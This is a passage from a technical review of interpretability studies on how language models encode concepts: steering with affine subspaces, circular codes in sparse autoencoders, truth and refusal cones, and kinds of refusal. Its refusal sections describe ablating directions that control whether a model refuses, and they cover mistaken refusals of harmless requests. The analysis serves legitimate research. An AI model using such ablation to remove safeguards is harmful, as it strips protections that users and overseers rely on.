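- factor analysis, which assumes a few hidden factors plus noise;
- a linear classifier that tells the values apart, whose main weight directions become L;
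- a version of that classifier with a penalty that favours few dimensions;
- the main directions among the differences between the averages of the values, e.g. lion minus parrot.

Of the other five methods, two find a single direction, one selects sparse autoencoder atoms, one uses the best match from a mixture of 9,000 Gaussian regions, and one fits a smooth curve through the averages of ordered values.

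To sample from an affine subspace, they draw each weight in q from a normal distribution centred on zero. They choose its spread so that as many samples as possible have the length of real activations. They then replace the model's activation h with (1 − α)h + αs, where s is the sampled point, and reduce α as the model generates text. Each test uses five ordinary instructions unrelated to the concept, with 30 samples for each, for 150 outputs in total.

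A language model, Qwen-3.6-27B, judges the outputs. The concept score corresponds to precision and runs from 0 to 2. An output scores 2 for a real wolf, 1 for a sports team called the Wolves and 0 if no animal appears. The diversity score corresponds to recall. It also runs from 0 to 2 and measures how evenly the outputs spread over individual values and over categories such as mammals and birds. Days have no categories, so their diversity score is twice the entropy of the days mentioned, divided by log 7. A method that produced only Monday and Tuesday, equally often, would score 2 × log 2 / log 7, or about 0.71. The judge also scores fluency and whether the output follows the instruction. The MAxBench score is the harmonic mean of all four scores, so one bad score lowers it sharply. For example, scores of 2, 2, 2 and 0.5 give 1.14.

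### Affine subspaces against single directions

The table shows average MAxBench scores over the six concepts. The affine subspace in the first row uses differences between averages, and the other four ways of finding L gave similar results.

| Method | Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affine subspace | 1.59 | 1.45 | 1.22 | 1.26 |
| Best Gaussian region | 1.40 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 1.30 |
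| Single direction (difference in means) | 1.04 | 1.14 | 1.10 | 0.74 |
| Sparse autoencoder atoms | 0.99 | 1.25 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| Random noise around the average | 1.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.75 | 1.71 | 1.61 |

Appapogu and colleagues conclude that a single direction does not capture concepts like these well. But their single directions differ from their affine subspaces in having no offset, as well as in number of dimensions. The affine methods scored about the same at every number of dimensions from 1 to 16, with slight gains for some concepts, so a line through the concept's average does nearly as well as a 16-dimensional subspace through it. Removing the offset from the subspaces lowered scores on all four models. A subspace's location therefore seems to matter more than its number of dimensions.

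The sampling also puts single directions at a disadvantage. A normal distribution centred on zero gives negative weights half the time, so without an offset, half of the samples point away from the concept. This is a fair test only if the concept is a line rather than a ray. Appapogu and colleagues also combine the sparse autoencoder atoms with weights of either sign, although the autoencoder never gives an atom a negative weight. The low scores for atoms are not evidence against cones, because none of the ten methods samples from a cone.

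On Gemma-3-1B, adding random noise in all directions around the average worked almost as well as the subspaces, which suggests that L hardly matters there. On the other three models the noise worked badly, so L must contribute something. L may help only by keeping the samples close to the average, since noise in thousands of dimensions can disturb everything else the activation encodes. Sampling from a random subspace with the same offset and number of dimensions would show whether that is all L does.

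Appapogu and colleagues also applied the methods to a list of unrelated nouns, which should not form a low-dimensional set. As expected, the nouns scored lower than the real concepts on Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.1-8B, and their scores improved with more dimensions. On Gemma-3-27B, and for some methods on Qwen-3.5-4B, some real concepts scored below the nouns, so there is little reason to think the methods found the right geometry for those concepts.

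Steering by sampling produced varied output. On Gemma-3-1B, steering with the subspace from factor analysis led the model to name an average of 72 animals that were not in the data used to fit the subspace, compared with 41 for a single direction. On Gemma-3-27B, the average was only 34, compared with 43 for a single direction. These counts do not show that each new animal has its own place in the subspace, because steering towards animals in general could also lead the model to name new ones. Asking in the prompt was better than steering at getting a model to write about a concept, except on the smallest model.

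### Does a curve do better on days?

For days, Appapogu and colleagues also fitted a closed curve through the averages of the seven days and sampled points along it. They report that the curve did best overall when it had all seven days. Their scores support this only for Gemma-3-27B, where the curve scored 1.93 and the best affine subspace 1.84. The two were almost equal on Qwen-3.5-4B (1.73 and 1.72), and on Llama-3.1-8B the curve scored 1.71, below all five affine methods. The affine methods, however, had some days missing. Under the same restriction, the curve scored 1.84, 1.64 and 1.69 on the three models and did not beat the best affine subspace on any of them.

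This is surprising if days lie on a circle, because nearly all points in a subspace are off the circle. The experiment on Mistral suggests a possible reason. If a model uses only the angle, a sample at the wrong distance from the centre still gives a valid day. In that case, good steering with a subspace does not show that the model's own activations fill it.

It is also unclear how models use the circle. Appapogu and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Feucht and colleagues subtitled "Llama uses standard addition to reason about cyclic concepts". If that is right, Llama may store the day on a circle without using the circle to do the arithmetic.

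### Four atoms around a circle

A sparse code with nonnegative weights can also represent a circle. For example, the unit circle around the origin can be represented with four atoms at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, which are v0 = (1, 0), v90 = (0, 1), v180 = (−1, 0) and v270 = (0, −1). The point at angle θ is (cos θ, sin θ), and it needs at most two atoms.

| Angle θ | Active atoms | Weights | Example |
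|---|---|---|---|
| 0° to 90° | v0, v90 | cos θ, sin θ | 30°: 0.87, 0.50 |
| 90° to 180° | v90, v180 | sin θ, −cos θ | 120°: 0.87, 0.50 |
| 180° to 270° | v180, v270 | −cos θ, −sin θ | 210°: 0.87, 0.50 |
| 270° to 360° | v270, v0 | −sin θ, cos θ | 300°: 0.87, 0.50 |

Only one atom is active at each boundary between quadrants. Each atom is active on half of the circle, with a weight that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 at the atom's angle and then falls back to 0.

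A two-dimensional subspace describes the same points using only v0 and v90 for every point, with weights cos θ and sin θ that can be positive or negative. But the subspace also contains points off the circle, such as the centre, (0.2, 0.1) and (3, 0). The four-atom code has the same problem, because its four quadrants together fill the plane. To exclude these points, we need to add the rule that the squares of the weights sum to 1, which isn't part of the definition of a subspace or a union of cones.

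If only one atom may be active, the code consists of four rays, and the point at 45° is 0.71 away from the nearest one. The largest error falls to 0.26 with 12 evenly spaced atoms and to 0.09 with 36. A very sparse code can therefore represent a circle with many atoms that each stand for a small arc. A researcher who inspects these atoms one at a time might mistake them for unrelated concepts.

The result also depends on where the origin is. When the circle is centred on the origin, the only convex cone in the plane that contains it is the plane itself. Moving the circle up by 1 into a third dimension gives the points (cos θ, sin θ, 1). Each point is then a weighted sum of three atoms, (2 cos φ, 2 sin φ, 1) with φ = 0°, 120° and 240°. The weight on each atom is (1 + cos(θ − φ)) / 3, which is never negative and is zero at only one point of the circle. One cone with three generators therefore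 contains the whole circle, and all three atoms are active except at three points.

### How sparse autoencoders tile a shape

Bhalla and colleagues studied which of these solutions sparse autoencoders find. They call such curved, low-dimensional shapes manifolds. An autoencoder captures a manifold if one fixed group of atoms, no larger than the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, rebuilds all of it. The three atoms of the raised circle do this. Otherwise, different atoms cover different parts, which they call tiling. If the sets of atoms active on different parts hardly overlap, the manifold is shattered. If the sets overlap a lot but no such group rebuilds the whole manifold, it is diluted.

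They prove that a group of k atoms can capture a manifold if the atoms span its k dimensions, the reconstruction error is low, and overlaps between atoms stay below the classical limit of 1/(2k − 1). For a circle, k is 2 and the limit is 1/3. The four-atom dictionary fails because v0 and v180 have an inner product of −1.

The theorem is about an idealised solver, as Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge, and this matters a lot for a circle. Their proof subtracts the manifold's offset and then uses a greedy pursuit that allows negative weights, so two atoms are enough for a plane. With nonnegative weights, two atoms reach only a wedge of less than 180°, so a circle around the origin needs at least three. A sparse autoencoder allows only nonnegative weights, so it cannot capture such a circle in the theorem's sense, even if its dictionary meets every condition.

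Bhalla and colleagues first tested autoencoders on artificial data, made by adding a few points from 48 known manifolds in 128 dimensions, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. The autoencoders captured the manifolds best with about four active atoms, shattering them with fewer and diluting them with more.

They then turned to layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, where days form a circle, years a helix, colours a curved bowl and temperatures a line. When they moved an activation gradually from the average for one value to the average for the next, the model's output also changed gradually, which suggests that the model uses the points in between. They trained autoencoders of five designs on this layer, most of them with 64 to 256 active atoms. For each of these manifolds, they added atoms one by one and measured how much of it the atoms explained. This share kept growing well after the number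 of atoms had passed the manifold's number of dimensions, so the autoencoders had diluted the manifolds. A few principal components described the same manifolds well.

Individual atoms behaved much like those in the circle example. On the days manifold, different atoms responded most strongly to different days. For years, some atoms responded to years with the same last digit, while others responded to years in the same decade. When Bhalla and colleagues compared the directions of atoms from different autoencoders, the atoms matched poorly. The autoencoders agreed closely when they compared activity on a single manifold, so the manifold is a more stable finding than any one atom.

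### Finding the atoms that belong together

If many atoms cover one manifold, a researcher has to work out which ones belong together. Engels and colleagues clustered atoms by direction, which works when the atoms are densely packed. For example, neighbours among 36 atoms on a circle have a cosine similarity of 0.98. The method fails for the four-atom code, where the cosine similarity between any two atoms is either 0 or −1.

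The atoms' activity is a better guide. Suppose that one input in ten mentions a day, with all angles equally likely. Each of the four atoms is then active on 5% of inputs. Neighbours such as v0 and v90 are active together on 2.5% of inputs, ten times as often as expected by chance, while v0 and v180 are never active together. Both patterns suggest that the atoms share a manifold.

Bhalla and colleagues measure such links with an Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets. If s_i is 1 when atom i is active and −1 when it isn't, the model sets the probability of a pattern of activity proportional to

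exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i),

where the first sum runs over pairs of atoms. The h_i account for how often each atom is active, and the J_ij for the direct links between pairs. Captured manifolds give mostly positive links, shattered ones strongly negative links, and diluted ones a mixture. Any strong link, positive or negative, counts as a sign that two atoms belong together.

On the artificial data, this method recovered the manifolds without labels, even when the autoencoder had not captured them. On Llama-3.1-8B, Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity in a small test of nine atoms, three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising links and a simpler measure, how often one atom is active when another is, separated the three groups best. The cosine between atoms and the correlation between their weights both failed. Applied to a full autoencoder, the Ising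 method found groups for temperature, colours, political bias and, unexpectedly, measurement error in scientific texts. Bhalla and colleagues still describe such recovery as unreliable, because many atoms respond to more than one thing and blur the groups.

They also compared several ways to display a manifold using a group of atoms. For days and colours, projecting the activations onto the linear span of three atoms showed the manifold more faithfully than using the nonnegative weights the autoencoder had assigned to those atoms. The atoms spanned the right subspace, but the code had broken up the manifold inside it.

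## Truth and refusal: cones of directions for a single concept

A simple factual statement is true or false, and a model either answers a request or refuses it, so truth and refusal each seem to need only one direction. Researchers first described them that way, but in 2025 two groups argued for cones. Each cone represents a single concept, so every mixture of its generators should have the same effect as the generators themselves.

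### From one truth direction to two

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark looked for a truth direction by giving language models simple statements labelled true or false. A common way to find such a direction is to take the difference of means, the average activation over true statements minus the average over false ones.

A direction that separates true from false affirmative statements, such as "Paris is the capital of France", fails to do so for negated ones, such as "Paris is not the capital of Spain". *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) explains this with two directions. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true for both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, points from false to true for affirmative statements but from true to false for negated ones.

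To see how this makes a probe fail, let τ be 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let p be 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. Suppose the part of the activation that depends on truth is τ·t_G + τp·t_P. The difference between true and false is then 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative statements and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. A probe fitted to affirmative statements uses t_G + t_P. On negated statements, it scores the true ones higher than the false ones by

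2⟨t_G + t_P, t_G − t_P⟩ = 2(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²).

If the two directions are equally strong, this is zero and the probe cannot separate true statements from false ones. If t_P is stronger, the probe labels true negated statements as false and false ones as true.

Bürger and colleagues found similar planes in Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral models from 2023 and 2024, which are now several generations old.

If t_G and t_P are perpendicular unit vectors, any probe in this plane can be written as a·(t_G + t_P) + b·(t_G − t_P). It classifies affirmative statements correctly when a is positive and negated ones correctly when b is positive. The probes that classify both correctly therefore fill the inside of a cone, even though the activations combine two directions with weights of either sign. So a cone of vectors that work does not imply that the activations form a cone.

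### How the cone search works

In *From Directions to Cones* (May 2025), Yu, Bulusu and colleagues searched for a cone of truth directions. They asked models to answer "Yes" or "No" to simple statements about cities, chemical symbols and kinds of animals. They required two properties of every vector v in the cone. Adding more of v to the activations should steadily increase the effect on the model's answers, and ablating v should turn true answers into untrue ones.

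The search turns these requirements into three losses, which are quantities to make as small as possible:

- The addition loss is −log P(Yes), averaged over false statements, with v added to the activations.
- The ablation loss is −log(1 − P(Yes)), averaged over true statements, with v ablated.
- The retention loss measures how much ablating v changes the model's responses to ordinary instructions, over 30 tokens. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.

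The total is a weighted sum of the three. To find a cone with k generators, the search then works as follows:

1. Start with k random vectors.
2. Compute the losses for each vector and for random mixtures with nonnegative weights.
3. Change the vectors slightly in the direction that reduces the losses.
4. Make the vectors perpendicular and of length 1, and repeat from step 2.

The fourth step uses the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which keeps the first vector, removes the second vector's component along the first, removes the third vector's components along both, and so on.

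Before searching for larger cones, Yu and colleagues trained single vectors at each layer. These vectors worked best at the last token position, in layers 60% to 75% of the way through the model.

To test a finished cone, they drew 64 sets of nonnegative weights from a uniform distribution and rescaled each resulting mixture of the generators to length 1. This method favours the middle of the cone. With five generators, it samples directions near the centre about 56 times as densely as directions near a generator, so it could easily miss weak spots at the edges.

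### Results for truth

The table shows the percentage of truthful answers that became untruthful after ablation, averaged over the sampled vectors. Yu and colleagues label the one-dimensional results as the difference-of-means direction. All the models date from 2024.

| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
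| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

Results from the three larger models support the claim that many different vectors can switch the answers. Ablation also had little effect on responses to ordinary instructions. Average divergences in the four models reported were between 0.026 and 0.045, below the limit of 0.1 that Yu and colleagues had set.

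No cone in the table does better than the single direction in the same model, although Yu and colleagues write that more dimensions generally improve the response to interventions. The results for Qwen2.5-3B also suggest that the search for cones is unreliable. Every four-dimensional cone with perpendicular generators contains two-dimensional ones, so the lower score at two dimensions probably reflects a poor search rather than a limit of the model.

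The cones also leave out at least one direction that works, the difference-of-means direction. In Gemma-2-9B, this direction has a cosine of only 0.23 with the first generator of the five-dimensional cone and practically zero with the other four, so it is about 77° from the nearest vector in the cone.

The cosines between the other generators and the difference-of-means direction are below 0.00000001 in absolute value, while two random directions in Gemma-2-9B's 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.017. Some step of the calculation almost certainly made the generators perpendicular to the difference-of-means direction. If so, the cosines would be near zero whatever the generators encoded, and they would not support Yu and colleagues' conclusion that the other generators encode additional structure.

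The search doesn't succeed for every concept, so its success on truth was not guaranteed. It found no meaningful cone for sentiment in film reviews, although earlier work had described sentiment with a single direction. For toxicity, Yu and colleagues could not find even one valid direction to use for making training targets. It is unclear from these failures whether the concepts lack cones or the search missed them.

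### Truth or agreement?

Training aims for a vector v that makes the model say "Yes" to false statements when added and "No" to true ones when ablated. A vector that makes the model more likely to agree with any statement, true or false, would meet both goals. The retention loss would hardly penalise such a vector, because most ordinary instructions do not ask for a yes or no.

Yu and colleagues got similar results when the models answered "true" or "false". When the output was unrestricted, the models sometimes answered in other languages, for example with "Sí". So the vectors affect more than one word, but a general tendency to agree would have the same effects. Asking whether each statement is false would be a better test, because the truthful answer to a true statement would then be "No". Yu and colleagues don't report this test, or any test on the negated statements where earlier truth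 directions failed.

### How one direction can produce a five-dimensional cone

Suppose a model has a single truth direction, the unit vector w, and answers "Yes" whenever its activation h satisfies ⟨w, h⟩ > 0. All activations share a component 14m, where m is a unit vector perpendicular to w. The activation h is w + 14m for true statements and −w + 14m for false ones.

Five perpendicular unit vectors can each have an inner product of about 0.32 with both w and m. If v is one of them, it passes both tests:

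- Adding 5v to the activation of a false statement raises ⟨w, h⟩ from −1 to about 0.6, so the answer changes to "Yes".
- The activation of a true statement has an inner product of about 4.7 with v. Ablating v therefore lowers ⟨w, h⟩ by about 0.32 × 4.7 = 1.5, from 1 to −0.5, and the answer changes to "No".

Nonnegative mixtures of the five vectors work too. If a mixture has length 1, its squared weights sum to 1, so the weights sum to at least 1. Its inner products with w and m are therefore at least as large as those of a single generator. If nothing else in the model depends on these components, ablation has no side effects either. The search could therefore report a five-dimensional truth cone in a model that has only one truth direction.

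The number of dimensions in such a cone depends on how small an inner product with w is enough to switch the answer. At most k perpendicular unit vectors can each have an inner product of at least 1/√k with w. If any vector with an inner product of at least 0.4 can switch the answer, the cone can have up to six generators. Adding the vectors at greater strength lowers the inner product they need and so allows more generators, which means that a five-dimensional cone need not reflect five aspects of truth.

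The search makes the generators perpendicular after every step, which prevents it from returning nearly the same vector five times. The right angles between them are therefore not a discovery about the model.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that finding several working directions does not prove that the representation of truth is nonlinear. They suggest the generators may correspond to things like certainty or subject area, but found no meaningful labels for them.

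### Refusal cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues developed the search method to study refusal in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (February 2025). In 2024, Arditi and colleagues had concluded that a single direction controls whether a model refuses. Wollschläger and colleagues tested seven chat models from 2024, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

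Wollschläger and colleagues found refusal cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, but the quality varied. In Gemma 2 2B, the weakest sampled vectors became much worse at five dimensions, and the researchers suggest that this model does not support a cone of that size. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models supported larger cones. This may be because their activations have more dimensions (5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter model, compared with 1,536 in the smallest). But 1,536 dimensions are more than enough for five perpendicular vectors, so the number of dimensions alone does not explain the limit.

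Their test of mixtures was stricter than the one for truth. They sampled 256 vectors evenly across the directions in each cone, without favouring the middle.

They also noticed that the generators tend to lose their effect before the mixtures do, because the generators lie on the cone's boundary. A single direction running through the middle of the cone would produce the same pattern, since the mixtures are closer to it than the generators are. The existence of the cones is therefore not enough to establish a more complex mechanism, though one remains possible.

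### Representational independence

Wollschläger and colleagues therefore asked whether different refusal directions work independently. Perpendicular directions might seem to do so. If r and v are perpendicular and v has length 1, ablating v leaves the component along r unchanged:

⟨r, x − ⟨v, x⟩v⟩ = ⟨r, x⟩.

But this holds only at the point of the edit. Later layers compute new vectors from the edited activation, and these may have a different component along r.

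For example, let r = (1, 0, 0), v = (0, 1, 0) and x = (1, 1, 10), and suppose the next layer adds the second coordinate to the first. Without ablation, the layer outputs (2, 1, 10), which has a cosine of about 0.20 with r. If we first ablate v, it outputs (1, 0, 10), which has a cosine of about 0.10 with r. Ablating v therefore roughly halves the cosine with r, even though r and v are perpendicular.

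Wollschläger and colleagues observed this effect in real models. They trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-of-means direction and found that ablating either one reduced the presence of the other in later layers. This suggests that perpendicular refusal directions can be part of the same chain of computation.

They proposed a stricter condition, which they call representational independence. Let x_l be the normal activation at layer l, and let x_l(−v) be the activation at that layer when the researchers ablate v at every layer. Two directions r and v are representationally independent over a set of layers if, at each of those layers,

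cos(x_l, r) = cos(x_l(−v), r) and cos(x_l, v) = cos(x_l(−r), v).

Ablating one direction must not change the activation's cosine with the other direction in any of those layers. This rarely holds exactly, because ablation shortens the activation and so slightly changes its cosine with other directions. The search therefore adds a penalty for the squared differences between the cosines before and after ablation, averaged over the first 90% of the layers.

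With this penalty, Wollschläger and colleagues found several refusal directions that were nearly independent of the difference-of-means direction and of one another. Each affected refusal more than random vectors did, though the effect weakened as they added more directions. They conclude that several independent mechanisms control refusal.

Independence shows only that neither direction works through the other in the measured layers, so both could still contribute separately to the same decision. Suppose a late layer adds the components along r and v and makes the model refuse if the sum is high enough. The two directions can then be fully independent, since changing one component leaves the other unchanged, even though a single mechanism uses both.

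Wollschläger and colleagues also report that the effects of intervening on several independent directions add up, which they take as evidence that the directions capture different aspects of refusal. But the effects would also add up in the example with parallel routes, because each route contributes part of the sum, so the result is better evidence for several routes than for several decisions.

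They acknowledge that optimising all the directions towards the same target responses may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms. They also cannot rule out other regions that control refusal. Independence is a condition on pairs of directions, so it does not establish that mixtures of independent directions control refusal, as a cone would require.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

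A model may refuse because a request is harmful or because it lacks the ability or information to answer. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and related behaviour. These include declining to write hate speech or give professional advice, being unable to transcribe audio, asking what an incomplete question means, and mistakenly refusing a harmless request. The three models they studied, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B-Chat, are from 2023 and 2024.

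Joad and colleagues computed a direction for each kind of refusal by taking the difference between the average activations for 32 prompts that call for it and for 32 harmless prompts. In Gemma, the cosines between these directions ranged from −0.06 (mistaken refusals and incomplete questions) to 0.92 (hate speech and help with crimes). Directions recomputed from other prompts of the same kind had average cosines of about 0.96 to 0.99, so the differences between kinds are too large to be sampling noise. The directions fell into two groups, one for safety and content rules and one for missing abilities or information.

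Most of the cosines were above 0.4, but this may be because ten of the 11 directions were computed by subtracting an average over prompts from the same harmless pool. Subtracting a shared average can produce cosines of about 0.5 between otherwise unrelated directions, as with the verb concepts that shared their base forms. The cosines therefore don't by themselves show that the directions share a refusal component.

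The steering results are better evidence for a shared component. Joad and colleagues added each direction to Gemma's activations on 100 prompts that it should refuse and 100 harmless ones. They chose the prompts so that the unsteered model handled half of each group correctly. At high strength, the model refused 92–100% of the first group and 93–100% of the second, whichever direction they used. These rates alone are weak evidence, because any direction that makes a model refuse everything reaches 100% on both groups.

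At a lower strength, the directions differed more. Gemma refused 91–99% of the prompts it should refuse, but its refusals of harmless prompts ranged from 38% to 82%. The directions for missing abilities or information had the lowest rates, at 38–40%. However, these directions mostly seem to need a higher strength to reach similar results. At twice the strength, the direction for requests that treat the model as a person made Gemma refuse 100% of the prompts it should refuse and 66% of the harmless ones. The direction for help with crimes reached 98% and 66% at the lower strength. The trade-off between wanted and unwanted refusals is therefore similar, though not identical, for most of the directions.

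The stated reason for refusing did change with the direction. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma with the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, the stated reason was its limits as an AI in all 25 of the refusals they classified. With the direction for incomplete questions, the stated reason was an unclear request in 76% of refusals. Most safety directions led to explanations about harm or ethics. The pattern was weaker in Llama, where the direction for requests that treat the model as a person most often led to safety explanations.

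These differences might reflect the topics of the prompts, so Joad and colleagues rewrote prompts to call for another kind of refusal while keeping the topic. After they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, the new direction raised the number of refusals citing such limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. Of the other five rewrites, three raised the number of refusals giving the intended reason by only four to seven, and two slightly lowered it. So the evidence that these directions track the reason for refusal more than the topic depends heavily on one of the six rewrites.

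Joad and colleagues' explanation is that all kinds of refusal share a core of sparse autoencoder atoms, and that other atoms are specific to certain kinds. Very different directions can share a component. For example, two directions with a cosine of −0.06 can each have a cosine of 0.69 with a third. If that third direction determines whether the model refuses, both will induce refusal, and their remaining components can affect the reason the model gives for refusing.

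This fits the idea that several routes lead to one mechanism, at least for inducing refusal. Removing directions separated the kinds of refusal more clearly. Refusals due to missing abilities or information partly depended on components that the safety direction did not capture, so a single direction does not account for all refusal behavior.

It also makes "single-concept cone" harder to define. A mixture of the directions for harmful requests and incomplete questions may still make a model refuse. The mixture represents the same concept as its generators if that concept is refusal, but if each reason for refusing is a separate concept, it combines two of them, as mixtures do in a cone generated by a dictionary.

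### Were negative weights tried?

Ablation cannot show a vector's sign, because v and −v define the same line and ablating either gives the same result. The reported switching rates for the truth cones all come from ablation. In one two-dimensional cone for a Qwen 2.5 model, the first generator has a cosine of −0.16 with the difference-of-means direction, and the second generator is perpendicular to that direction. No vector in this cone therefore has a positive cosine with the difference-of-means direction, but the switching rate could not show this.

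Adding a vector does test its sign, and the addition loss rewards vectors that work when added. Wollschläger and colleagues also found that subtracting a single refusal direction has the opposite effect from adding it. But neither group reports results for mixtures that give some generators positive weights and others negative weights.

The coefficients on five generators can have 32 combinations of signs. Ablating a vector has the same effect as ablating its opposite, so this leaves 16 cases to test, and the samples from the cone cover only one. If mixtures from the other 15 also worked, the directions that work for ablation would fill the whole five-dimensional subspace.

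Wollschläger and colleagues allow only nonnegative weights because they expect negative ones to have opposing effects and weaken the intervention. That is plausible, but one would expect the same if the concept had a single direction. In the example with one truth direction, v1 − v2 has an inner product of zero with both w and m, so neither adding nor ablating it changes the answer. If mixtures with negative weights were found to fail, that would be evidence against a subspace, but it would not favour a cone over a single direction.

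Both searches look for vectors that change a model's behaviour, but the dispute is about which activations the model itself produces. If truth were represented as a cone with several dimensions, we would expect the difference in activations between a true statement and its false counterpart to vary across statements, with each difference a nonnegative mixture of several generators. Yu and colleagues did not measure whether it does. In the example, every true statement differs from its false counterpart by 2w, so the differences lie on a single ray even though the search can find a five-dimensional cone.

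## Sparse autoencoder features: do the cones come from the model or the tool?

The searches for truth and refusal cones each started from a chosen concept, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need one. It learns a dictionary of thousands of atoms from a model's activations and approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few atoms. Researchers then try to work out what each atom stands for. Nearly all SAEs in use allow only nonnegative weights, so they describe any model's activations with cones. Even if an SAE approximates the activations well, that may be only weak evidence that the cones come from the model.

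### Why an SAE can only return cones

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation x into a code z with one weight per atom, and a decoder, which turns the code back into an approximation x̂:

z = g(Wx + c), x̂ = Dz + b.

The columns of D are the atoms. Training adjusts D, W, b and c to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λR(z),

where R penalises codes that are not sparse. The function g decides which atoms are active, and there are three common choices:

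- ReLU sets negative scores to zero.
- JumpReLU sets every score below a positive threshold to zero.
- TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero, along with any negative ones among the k. It needs no penalty.

ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK never return negative weights, so x̂ − b is always a nonnegative sum of atoms. TopK also limits the number of active atoms, so its reconstructions form a sparse union of cones with their tips at b instead of the origin. ReLU and JumpReLU set no hard limit, but the sparsity penalty keeps the number of active atoms low. An SAE trained on random numbers would have these same properties.

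*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) derives these encoders from sparse coding. If all the weights start at zero, a single step to reduce the error gives each atom a score equal to its inner product with x − b. Negative scores then become zero, because weights can't be negative. This is the first step of the nonnegative least squares method described earlier. An SAE stops after this step, but learning W separately from the atoms recovers some of the lost accuracy.

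Low reconstruction error cannot show that a model's concepts have only one sign, because an SAE can represent a signed concept with two opposite atoms. Suppose a model stores gender on a line, as t·g with t between −1 and 1. An SAE with the atoms g and −g can reconstruct every such activation perfectly, using one nonnegative weight at a time. The same method works for any signed code. For example, a union of subspaces with 1,000 atoms and k = 3 is the same set as a sparse union of cones with those atoms, their 1,000 negatives and k = 3.

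The atoms themselves are more informative. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) report in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that trained SAEs often contain pairs of nearly opposite atoms. This is unlikely to be chance, since two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.04. Each pair may be two halves of a single axis. But superposition can also put two unrelated rare features at opposite ends of a line, as in the earlier example h = f1 − f2, so researchers have to check what both atoms mean.

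### Letting weights be negative

Zhu and colleagues removed the sign constraint with AbsTopK, an encoder that keeps the k scores with the largest absolute values. For the scores 3, −5, 1 and 2 with k = 2, TopK keeps 3 and 2, while AbsTopK keeps −5 and 3. AbsTopK's reconstructions form a union of subspaces, shifted by b.

They trained TopK, JumpReLU and AbsTopK SAEs on middle layers of GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. Only Qwen3-4B is from 2025. The dictionaries had 16 atoms per dimension, and k was about a tenth of the number of dimensions (256 for Qwen3-4B).

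AbsTopK had the lowest reconstruction error at most of the sparsity levels Zhu and colleagues tried. This is weak evidence about the model, because any nonnegative code is also a valid signed code, so the best signed code can never do worse with the same atoms and the same k. They also ran six tests from SAEBench, a public benchmark for SAEs. The table shows averages over two layers of each model.

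| Test | What a high score means | TopK | JumpReLU | AbsTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation removal | Deleting atoms stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant attribute | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Deleting the atoms for one class harms only that class's probe | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| RAVEL | Changing one fact about an entity leaves its other facts alone | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
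| Sparse probing | A few atoms are enough to classify a text | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Unlearning | Suppressing atoms removes dangerous biological knowledge | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Absorption | Atoms for general concepts do not go silent on special cases | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

AbsTopK was best in 40 of the 48 individual comparisons and tied in one, so Zhu and colleagues overstate its results when they write that it wins across the entire suite. On Qwen3-4B, for example, TopK was better at sparse probing in one of the two layers.

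The largest gains came on the two tests that delete atoms. In one, spurious correlation removal, a classifier learns to tell professors from nurses by training only on male professors and female nurses, and researchers then delete gender atoms to stop it from relying on gender. If one AbsTopK atom represents both genders, deleting it removes the whole gender axis, whereas a nonnegative SAE needs two deletions. We would therefore expect these gains if some atoms represent both ends of a contrast.

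The direct evidence for such atoms is a case study. In pairs of sentences that differed only in "man" or "woman", one atom had a positive weight for "man" and a negative weight for "woman". So AbsTopK can store a contrast in a single atom, but in other atoms the positive and negative sides might stand for unrelated things. To learn how common such contrasts are, we would need to count the atoms in the whole dictionary whose two sides have opposite meanings.

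A negative AbsTopK weight can also just mean less of the concept than usual, because the offset b may already contain some of it. This matters mainly for common concepts, since a rare one hardly affects a typical activation.

### A retest with the same training recipe

Nelson and colleagues compared TopK and AbsTopK again, using the same initialisation, normalisation and number of training steps. They trained SAEs with 4,096 atoms and k = 40 on activations from Pythia-160M and DINOv2, an image model from Meta, both from 2023. They also made artificial activations from 4,096 random atoms, with weights equally likely to be positive or negative. To measure stability, they trained each SAE several times from different random starting points and matched the atoms between runs, ignoring their signs.

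| Measure | Data | TopK | AbsTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | Artificial | 0.447 | 0.318 |
| | Pythia-160M | 0.166 | 0.177 |
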